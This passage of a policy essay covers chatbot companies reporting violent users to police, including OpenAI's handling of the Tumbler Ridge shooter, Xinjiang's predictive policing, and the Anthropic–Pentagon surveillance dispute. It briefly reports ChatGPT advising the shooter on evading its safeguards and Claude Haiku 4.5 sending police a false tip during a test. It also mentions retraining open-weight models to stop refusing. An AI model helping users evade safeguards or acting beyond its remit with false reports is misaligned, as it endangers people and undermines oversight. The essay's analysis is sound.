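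OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The company presents these figures as evidence that the chatbot behaved well. They also raise the question of why so many refusals did not bring the second account to a reviewer's attention, although it is unclear how many came after the ban. This may be partly because she had learned how to avoid attention. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a report that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards.

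On 10 February 2026 she shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Dozens of other people were hurt. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days after the shootings, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them in June.

### What a report might have changed

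British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit against OpenAI that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But the police already knew the attacker. In 2023 they went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. Doctors had hospitalized her against her will, and officers had at one point taken guns from the house and later returned them, though she used different guns in the attack.

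Officers who had already returned the guns might have treated a report from an American software company as one more worry about a troubled teenager. But they could also have learned from it that she was now describing gun violence at length. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize firearms from someone dangerous, and the conversations might have helped them get one. An investigation might also have identified other people involved. In October 2026 American authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with her to plan the attack, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026). A report would probably have improved the chances of stopping her, but the evidence does not support the province's confidence that a single call would have been enough.

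OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police was flawed because it required an attack to be imminent. Staff could apply it correctly and still not report someone planning an attack eight months away, even though the police have time to stop people who plan slowly. A boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in 2025 had used ChatGPT to prepare for nearly four months. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked it how to ready his shotgun about three minutes before he began firing. His question was a much clearer sign of imminent violence, but it came far too late for anyone to review it and send a patrol.

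Banning a dangerous user without telling the police can also make that person harder to track. Threat assessment specialists, who judge whether a worrying person is likely to attack, told Mother Jones that people often work around bans. After a ban, one person used a chatbot to produce threatening material and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought that OpenAI had been trying to limit its risk by cutting ties with a user it had banned and leaving her to use another chatbot.

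### OpenAI's referral threshold

A referral threshold is a company's rule for when to report a flagged user to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the steps the company takes before a referral. Automated tools, including classifiers, language models and lists of blocked terms, search for signs of a violation. Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, its context and the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Some escalated cases get a deeper investigation, in which mental health and behavioural experts help rate the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

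Users can appeal against a ban. An appeal can restore an account, but it cannot take a name back out of police files.

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI's policy was that it "may refer" a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer people who were a danger only to themselves. The rule still uses the words "imminent" and "credible", but OpenAI now requires less evidence. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer a case. She said that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

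O'Leary wrote that the work on the new criteria took place "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have relaxed its rule before the shooting. If it did, applying the new rule to accounts it had already banned for violence might have led a reviewer to re-examine the shooter's account in time. A company could recheck old cases whenever it changes its threshold, since they are few compared with the new flags it receives each week.

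OpenAI also promised the Canadian government a direct contact for the police, better detection of returning users and more transparency about its reports. But neither the letter nor the April document gives the number of people OpenAI has reported for planned violence, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports the looser threshold produces. The company does publish such counts for child abuse material.

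### The weekly load

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. At that scale, even a very selective system gives reviewers a lot to read. The staff figures below assume that each review takes half an hour and that reviewers work 40 hours a week.

| Users flagged each week | Reviews a week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 15 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 150 |
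| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million | 15,000 |

A large company can afford 150 reviewers, but it may not be able to keep the flags down to one user in 100,000, because disturbing conversations are common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The same share today would be 1.8 million people a week. Talk of killing others may be much rarer, but novelists, gamers, history students and angry employees all produce some.

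If 100 users a year were preparing a mass shooting and the software flagged each of them once, about one review in 6,200 would concern a real attacker, at 12,000 reviews a week. If the reviewers referred all 100 to the police, along with 1 per cent of the other cases, the police would receive about 6,300 reports a year, of which one in 63 would concern a real attacker. That would be a good reason for an officer to make a phone call or talk to a school, but not to break down a door. The calculation assumes that reviewers never dismiss a real attacker, but at Tumbler Ridge they saw the attacker's account and did not report it.

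### A threat the user called a joke

In August 2026 a user told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police, who neither detained nor charged him. He told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking.

The report may well have been correct in detecting a threat, though it was apparently wrong as a prediction of murder. A threat to kill someone is a defined act and can be a crime even if the speaker never meant to carry it out. The Anthropic employee who spoke to the police said he was not worried about his own safety but wanted the incident on record.

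Police then have to make the judgement the company did not make, and they may have little evidence to base it on. The American Prospect notes that Anthropic refused to show officers the messages, citing internal policy. The police therefore had the man's name but could not independently check the company's reading of the conversation. Withholding the messages protected some of his privacy, but someone reported to the police may be better off if officers can see from the context that he was joking.

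Anthropic reported threats to its staff or offices to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to police records. Five of these threats came through Claude or customer support, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), and in all five cases the company gave the police details that identified the user. In June, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An employee found a history of violence in a background check and considered the threat credible, although the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said Anthropic had done what it was supposed to do.

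In July another user threatened to bomb Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. The company filed its report the next day, which would have been too late to prevent an attack. The analyst who made the report did not think the threat was credible, partly because no attack had happened.

These nine cases cover only one city and one kind of victim, so they are not a full count. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic also reported a woman who allegedly threatened in a chat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office in Florida, and how deputies arrested her at home. The arrest shows that deputies took her words seriously, but it does not show that she would have carried out an attack.

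In all these cases, people decided to make the report. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) is a warning about letting models report on their own. During a test in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the tip ended up marked as spam.

### Whether text can reveal an intention

In 2018 the FBI published a study of 63 people who carried out shootings in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Fifty-six per cent had revealed their intention to someone else beforehand, which threat assessment specialists call leakage. Among those aged 17 or younger, the figure was 88 per cent. The study included only people who had attacked, so its figures are a guide to what share of attackers might be identified through leakage (sensitivity), but not to how many people say similar things and never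 hurt anybody.

Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2018) examined 1,865 cases in which Virginia schools had assessed a threat made by a student. Few of the students tried to carry out their threat. The odds of an attempt were about 12 times higher when the school's team had classed the threat as serious, which suggests that trained people can separate dangerous threats from the rest to a useful degree. The teams had more to judge by than the words of the threat, because they could interview the student, ask teachers and parents what had been happening, and find out whether there was a gun at home. Classing a threat as serious may also have led schools to prevent some attempts, in which case the figure understates how well the teams identified dangerous threats.

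A chatbot company has little to judge a user by except the text of their conversations. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation from one that is likely to lead to harm. The Florida State suspect asked about the legal fate of school shooters and about the busiest time at the student union. The first question might come from a criminology student, and the second from anyone hoping to avoid a queue. But the same person asked both and also expressed suicidal thoughts, and that combination is more worrying than any single message. Software that analyzes months of conversation could detect such combinations. It would also flag many harmless people who had asked a few dark questions, as Pollanen's calculation about matching any 15 of 1,000 indicators suggests.

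The case for using chatbot conversations anyway is that only the company can see them, whereas a classmate may see a threat on social media and report it. The specialists Mother Jones interviewed consider these conversations a new and detailed form of leakage. They describe a growing number of serious cases, but their work is confidential, so there is no way to tell how fast the number is growing or how many alarms were false. If the specialists are right, a flagged conversation is most useful as a tip for a local team that can collect the missing facts. A company acting alone can ban the user or call the police, and often neither is the right response to a disturbed 17-year-old.

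### Chicago's list

In 2013, Chicago police began using the Strategic Subject List, which drew on police records instead of text to rank the people thought most likely to be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The pilot version had 426 names and relied heavily on whether someone had been arrested alongside people who were later murdered. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, evaluated it in 2016.

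Of 405 people murdered in Chicago over about a year, three were on the list. About one person in 142 on the list was murdered, compared with roughly one Chicagoan in 6,700, so the people on it faced about 47 times the average risk. That would be a large increase in risk by medical standards, but the list was still nearly useless for identifying who would be murdered. More than 99 per cent of the victims were not on it, and more than 99 per cent of the people on it were not murdered that year.

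RAND compared people on the list with similar people who were not and found no difference in their chance of being shot or killed. Those on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, and the researchers thought officers were probably using it to look for suspects after shootings. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names. Chicago later extended the scoring to almost 400,000 people and abandoned it in 2019.

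The evaluation tested an early version, and three deaths are too few for a precise estimate of risk. The lack of guidance is the most important finding for chatbot companies. Police in British Columbia also had the attacker's name years before the attack. Sending police more names will help only if someone has the time and authority to visit the person, offer treatment or remove a gun.

### The duty to warn

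On 21 September 2026 British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. They want the company to pay for policing, health care and replacing the school. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) lists eight claims, including that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police, that it aided and abetted the shooting, and that it publicly undertook to detect threats and then did so carelessly. By November the court had 41 suits over the shooting.

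The claim about warning the police relies on a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. No court has extended that duty to an AI company. In the 1976 case, a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her, so the case also shows that telling the police may not be enough.

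Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that the duty should apply because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Another difficulty for Stacey is that California's rule for therapists concerns threats against people who can reasonably be identified, and it is not yet public whether the attacker named anyone in June 2025.

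Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported dozens of motions to dismiss in September, and OpenAI argued that British Columbia was the better place for the cases. In November it asked the judge to reject the cases, arguing that it had no duty to warn. The court had not decided that question by early December. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the attacker's conversations entirely secret, but she allowed the parties to black out instructions for making weapons and references to third parties. The two sides still have to agree on how much of the full log to publish. If most of it becomes public, outsiders will be able to judge whether the reviewers missed a clear warning.

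Canada may change the law before the American courts rule. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced on 10 June 2026, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. The Canadian Press' *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026) says the bill includes protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who leads an AI safety group in Canada, thinks the bill's effect will depend heavily on the details. A crisis protocol could range from displaying a helpline number to calling the police.

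In late September, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that British Columbia's attorney general had separately asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that people can be held accountable for what AI systems do. It did not report that a bill was before Parliament.

### The case against a duty to monitor

Requiring companies to report what they already know is different from requiring them to monitor users. The civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far", although she takes the danger of mass killings seriously. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police often respond badly to accurate warnings. He still thinks companies should be liable when their chatbots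 encourage violence. Such liability would give companies a reason to change how their chatbots answer, without requiring them to report anyone.

In the United States, a law that required companies to monitor users could also make some of the resulting evidence unusable in court. Under the Constitution, the government normally needs a warrant to search private material, and courts can treat a company that searches on the government's orders as its agent. This is one reason why American law does not require companies to search for child abuse images.

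Limiting the duty to what a company knows also rewards companies for not knowing. The claim that OpenAI undertook to detect threats and did it badly could not succeed against a competitor that never looked for them. But if courts penalize companies only for failing to report, companies will report almost anything. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by shielding companies from liability if they follow a published threshold for reporting, and by requiring them to disclose how many users they report and how many of those reports led to anything.

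People may also stop confiding in chatbots. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in a 2014 study and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5 per cent, possibly because patients hid their thoughts or therapists avoided treating them. The effect is surprisingly large given how few killers are in therapy, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. A chatbot also offers much less help than a therapist, so people lose less by not confiding in one. Still, ChatGPT told the Tumbler Ridge attacker hundreds of times to seek help, and it can give such advice only to people who tell it what they are thinking.

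### Where no company is watching

These reports depend on the company being able to read the conversation. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through their employers, under contracts that largely keep the content from OpenAI. The company reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but someone in the industry told Mother Jones that they are often "a total blind spot". One specialist with half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots said most concerned possible violence at work.

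Open-weight models leave a larger gap in reporting. Their developers publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable hardware can use one at home. No classifier sends the conversation to a reviewer, and no company can ban or report the user. The user can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests. A new law could restrict the developer's next release but would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

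How much open-weight models weaken monitoring depends on the attack. The largest ones need expensive or rented computers, and a company that rents them out could do some monitoring. Smaller ones run on a laptop. Someone designing a pathogen would want the most capable model available, but a school shooter needs very little technical help and could get it from a small model. Many dangerous people will not even take the precaution of using an open-weight model. The Tumbler Ridge attacker went back to OpenAI after it banned her, and the company says her use fell by more than 90 per cent only after she wrote that she would switch to another AI model.

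## Xinjiang's predictive policing platform

Officials in Xinjiang, a region in China's far north-west, set out to monitor every resident. About 13 million of the region's roughly 25 million people are Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. After riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009 and a market bombing there in 2014, the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism and greatly intensified it from late 2016. The campaign relied on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that gathers data on all residents and flags people for officials to investigate. It is the closest real system to Bostrom's proposal to monitor everyone.

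### From a petrol pump to a police visit

Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from the phone app that officials use in the field. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a Berlin security company reverse-engineered a copy of the app from November 2017. The investigators had no password and did not connect to the central system, so they could see what officials had to check and report, but not how the central software chose its targets.

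The platform collects data from street cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, petrol stations, package deliveries and the visitor registers of schools and housing estates. Other devices record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints have "data doors" that secretly collect these identifiers from everyone who walks through. Officials add details by hand, including height, blood type and religious practice, and the system links everything to each person's national identity number.

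At some petrol stations, drivers have to swipe an identity card. If the person buying fuel is not the car's registered owner, the platform sends an alert to an officer, who has to find out why. The officer picks a reason from a menu, such as a borrowed, rented or recently sold car, and reports whether the case is suspicious and needs further investigation. Alerts about unusual electricity use work the same way, and acceptable explanations include new appliances, renovation and farming.

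Much of the system appears to consist of simple if-then rules like these, although officials advertised it as sophisticated prediction. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who went on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, have too many children or seldom use their front door. People who have stopped using a smartphone are also on the list, and the app treats 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

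Rules this broad can flag a large part of any population. If an innocent person had a 1 per cent chance of fitting each type, independently of the others, about 30 per cent of innocent people would fit at least one. The platform can also flag someone for investigation because a relative has a new phone number or has been abroad for too long.

### One week in June 2017

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners published the China Cables, leaked government documents about the camps and the platform. Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019) reports that China's government called them "pure fabrication and fake news". ICIJ had linguists and other experts examine the documents, including a specialist in classified Chinese documents who judged them very authentic.

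One of the documents, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. That week the platform gave local officials the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people.

| What happened to them | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" camps | 15,683 | 64% |
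| Detained as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The bulletin has no category for people officials cleared. Officials locked up 89 per cent of the people in the first three rows and put the rest under surveillance. In Queensland, by comparison, human reviewers rejected about 96 per cent of the road cameras' flags. Many of the people in the fourth row had moved away, died or used somebody else's papers. The bulletin describes people who are hard to check as "risks within risks" and orders officials to pursue them.

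At that pace, officials in the four prefectures would have sent about 815,000 people to camps in a year. A single week may not be typical, but this figure is consistent with the estimates of up to one million detainees that Human Rights Watch considers credible.

The checks on the platform's flags failed partly because the officials doing them were under pressure. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and the campaign also targeted officials the authorities thought disloyal, so an official who wrongly cleared someone took a personal risk. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) quotes an official who said arrest quotas led his colleagues to detain drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with their neighbours.

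The same official said that he and his colleagues later rarely marked anyone as suspicious. They had too many checks to do properly, so they asked leading questions, such as whether a villager had been working in the fields, and accepted a yes. This carelessness spared some people from the camps, though earlier careless use of the system had filled them. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, which compares the IJOP with five other systems, finds that such careless use can make human oversight meaningless.

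### What a correct flag would be

The platform's precision depends on what counts as a correct flag. If only people planning violence count, its precision was probably very low. The four prefectures had about 10 million people. Suppose one in 10,000 was preparing an attack, a hundred times the rate in the earlier example of a country of 300 million. Even if the platform had flagged all 1,000 of them that week, about 96 per cent of its flags would have been wrong.

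The government's own records also suggest low precision. Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, most of whom the platform had apparently flagged for lawful behaviour. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions, but did not allege that any of these detainees had committed, supported or plotted violence. About four in five people on the list were there because of something a relative or other contact had done. The list includes a woman whose recorded offences were one trip to Kashgar and one night in Hotan, both in 2013. Another woman had received four calls from abroad, and when Human Rights Watch rang the number, her sister answered.

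If a flag counts as correct whenever the authorities regard the person as untrustworthy, precision can approach 100 per cent. The figure then has no value as evidence, because the same officials write the rules and decide who has broken them. Being "born after the 1980s" is a recorded reason for detention, so hardly any flag could count as a false positive.

A separate system for searching phones shows how accurate matching can be used to enforce a bad rule. Police made residents of Urumqi install an app that calculated a hash of each media file and compared it with a list of about 50,000 files they called violent or terrorist. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2023), the app searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times over nine months and found listed files on about 1,400 of them, or one in 860.

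The app used exact hashes, so accidental matches should have been extremely rare. But 57 per cent of the roughly 1,000 different files it found were common religious material, including readings of the Quran. Only 4 per cent of the flagged phones, or about 56, held files that Human Rights Watch could identify as calling for violence. The true number may be higher, because 48 per cent of the phones held files that the researchers could not identify. Even a video calling for violence would be weak evidence that the phone's owner was planning an attack.

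As critics of client-side scanning would expect, the list also included political material, such as a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The police appear to have added more than 21,000 items to the list between 2018 and 2019.

People had little chance of correcting a mistake. A man the police had released from detention told Human Rights Watch that he moved freely for a week before an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. An officer explained that the list changed every day and advised him to avoid public places. When the man asked if he should just stay home, the officer said that would be better.

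### The staff behind the software

The platform needed far more people than its promoters' talk of automation suggests. Chen Quanguo, who became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary in August 2016, built a dense network of small street-corner police stations. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold estimated that it would include about 7,500 stations, and counted roughly 100,000 advertised security jobs in his first year. The government had also sent 200,000 officials and employees of state companies to visit homes since 2014. Some stayed with families and entered what they learned into the app.

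The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is the usual comparison. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, or one staff member or informer for every 59 people. Xinjiang's 100,000 advertised jobs and 200,000 home visitors together amount to one for about every 80 residents, or one for every 43 Turkic Muslims, the campaign's main targets.

These ratios are rough because some of the advertised jobs may have stayed empty, the home visitors did not all serve at the same time, and the count leaves out Xinjiang's existing police. Stasi informers also worked in secret and part-time. Still, Xinjiang seems to have needed a large workforce even with its cameras and databases.

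Only a small part of this workforce was needed to follow up the week's 24,412 names. At four hours per case, that would have taken about 2,400 full-time staff. Collecting the data, running the checkpoints, answering the many smaller alerts and guarding the camps took much more work. Zenz found that the region's spending on domestic security nearly doubled in 2017, to 58 billion yuan. That was about $350 per resident and more than 5 per cent of the region's economic output. It was also more than the $140 per person that Bostrom assumed for his worldwide system, but Xinjiang's figure includes ordinary policing, courts and prisons.

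Officials later also consulted the platform when vetting applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and when choosing politically reliable people for a programme that sends Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. In January 2020, the company that built the platform won a contract worth 281 million yuan for a similar one in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim minority.

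### Language models in Chinese policing

Language models could now do some of the reading and form-filling that wore out officials in Xinjiang. There is little public evidence that Chinese police use them this way, and some of it comes from people who used an American chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user who asked for help with a proposal for software to track Uyghurs' travel and compare it with police records. The request shows that someone was interested in such a tool, but not that anyone built it.

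OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another banned user, whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports about operations against the Chinese government's critics at home and abroad. The reports described using AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, and produce posts. According to one report, teams in the user's province had tried two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and an image recognition program. OpenAI could not confirm this.

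The police apparently ran these models on their own computers, where no foreign company could monitor or ban them. OpenAI learned of the work only because one person also used ChatGPT. The operation still needed many people, and one report mentioned 300 operators in a single province. Some of the work took place offline. The user described police arresting and interrogating a young woman whom they suspected of making a pro-Taiwan post.

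A language model in a system like the IJOP could assess what people write as well as whom they call. It could also make each check more thorough, which would help some innocent people if officials wanted to clear them. But overworked officials in Xinjiang spared people by ticking the harmless answer, and fatigue would not lead software to do the same.

### Whether the attacks stopped

China's government says its measures ended terrorism in Xinjiang, and officials often date the last attack to December 2016. But local officials reported that attackers with knives killed five people in Pishan county in February 2017, so the claim depends partly on what counts as terrorism. The earlier violence was real, and large attacks may well have become rarer. However, the government tightly controls information about violence in the region, and no independent investigators have been able to check the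 government's claim.

In 2019 the government also said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that this is not a count of violent people. Even if all of them were terrorists, the authorities would have sent about 77 people to camps for each terrorist arrested, assuming one million detainees.

A real fall in attacks would not show that the platform could identify attackers. One million detainees would be about one in 13 of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims. Detaining that share at random would remove about 8 per cent of future attackers, and detaining mostly young men would probably remove more. The government also took away passports, restricted travel and put police on street corners. Any of these measures could have prevented attacks without an algorithm.

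Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information to counter genuine terrorism was not one of the platform's central goals, since most of the behaviour it flags has no clear link to violence. The platform was far more effective at controlling a population than at countering terrorism. That control involved mass detention without trial, which the UN human rights office said in 2022 may amount to crimes against humanity. An estimated half a million people were still in prison that September.

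### Facial recognition and protest

There is better evidence that surveillance can suppress protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of unrest across China with records of police purchases of facial recognition. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

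Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. Its effect is hard to measure because police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the cameras caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which the police cannot control. They compared how much unrest rose when the weather favoured it in places whose police had bought a lot of facial recognition and in places whose police had bought little.

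The same weather led to less unrest where the police had more of the technology. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference, which suggests the effect came from policing and not from general wealth or modernity. Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs, so Xinjiang's recruitment drive was not an inevitable result of buying cameras.

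The study measures unrest using a database of news reports. If police with better surveillance also keep more protests out of the news, some of the apparent fall in unrest may be a fall in reporting. The researchers do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability, but their result supports the fear that surveillance could make a tyranny harder to remove.

The purchases also strengthened the industry. Firms that won their first police contract in a place with recent unrest were producing about 49 per cent more software within two years, including commercial products. They also became more likely to export.

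### Effects on the people watched

No independent researcher can run a survey on trust in Xinjiang, so the best causal evidence on what surveillance does to people comes from East Germany. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring counties on either side of Stasi district borders. The Stasi's district offices recruited informers at different rates, so two such counties could have similar people and economies but different numbers of informers per head. If the counties differed after German reunification, spying is a plausible cause.

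*The long-term costs of government surveillance* found that people in counties with more Stasi spying trusted one another and public institutions less, long after the Stasi had gone. It also found lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment in those counties. Distrust could explain some of the economic damage, since starting a business or hiring a stranger requires some trust.

These results come from comparing counties with heavier and lighter spying, because no East German county was free of it. They also concern informers, who were often friends or colleagues. Cameras give people less reason to suspect their friends, so their effect on trust between people may be smaller. But the Xinjiang authorities also placed officials in people's homes and detained people because of what their relatives did, which would give family members good reason to be wary of one another.

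Surveillance can also change what people read, even where they face little risk of punishment. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney later examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Visits had been rising before the revelations but fell by 20 to 30 per cent afterwards, depending on the calculation. The sudden reversal fits self-censorship better than a loss of interest in the subject, though that may explain some of the fall.

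The people visiting those articles were mostly free to read what they liked. In Xinjiang, residents told Human Rights Watch that they did not know which files or apps the police had banned, and many stopped saying anything of substance to relatives and neighbours or on social media. A vague rule can silence more people than a precise one, because people avoid everything that might break it. This silence also deprives the police of information, since people who fear that any remark could send them to a camp are unlikely to report a neighbour who is planning an attack.

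## Bought data and language models in the United States

American agencies can buy many of the kinds of records that Xinjiang's police collected by order. Phone apps and advertising firms log where people go and what they read online, brokers sell the logs, and agencies can buy them without a warrant. Agencies have long had more of this data than their staff could read. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, partly over whether language models should be used to analyze it.

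### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that on 24 February 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

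The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But he pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, and argued that AI can now combine these records, which look harmless individually, into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

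Bought data seems to have been a main point of disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to press reports summarised by The Decoder, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, pushed for permission to process commercial data, including location and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return, it wanted a binding promise to keep commercial data on Americans off limits, which the Pentagon refused to give.

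Anthropic's offer would still have exposed some Americans' messages to its models. EPIC, an American privacy group, notes that surveillance under one section of that Act collects Americans' communications with foreigners, and that the government claims the right to search them without a warrant.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

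### The designation in court

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first statute was unlawful. Congress had written that law to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage them, because it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. She concluded that the government was punishing the company for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written "I think we are very close here" to Amodei about a possible contract the day after the date on the formal designation.

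The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second statute. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court upheld the designation on 25 September, finding that Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. One of the three judges dissented. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

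Neither case will settle whether the Pentagon may use AI on Americans' commercial data. If Anthropic wins, it keeps the right to refuse the work without punishment, but the Pentagon can hire another company to do it.

### The government's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, officials who answer to voters should decide how to use a lawful tool.

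Some opponents of the designation also find this persuasive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that he would probably have rejected Anthropic's terms too if he were defence secretary. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite links if Musk decided that Congress had not authorised a war. Patel objects that the government tried to ruin a company for refusing to sell, when it could have bought from a competitor.

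The Spokesman-Review reports the argument that American intelligence would fall behind if it did not use "open-source" data about adversaries. Foreign spy services can buy the same data from brokers, so a ban on buying it would leave American agencies knowing less than their rivals. This is a strong argument for studying foreign officers and weapons buyers. It is weaker against Anthropic's demand, which concerned only Americans, although an agency may not be able to tell from a broker's file of phone locations who is American.

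### What the law lets agencies buy

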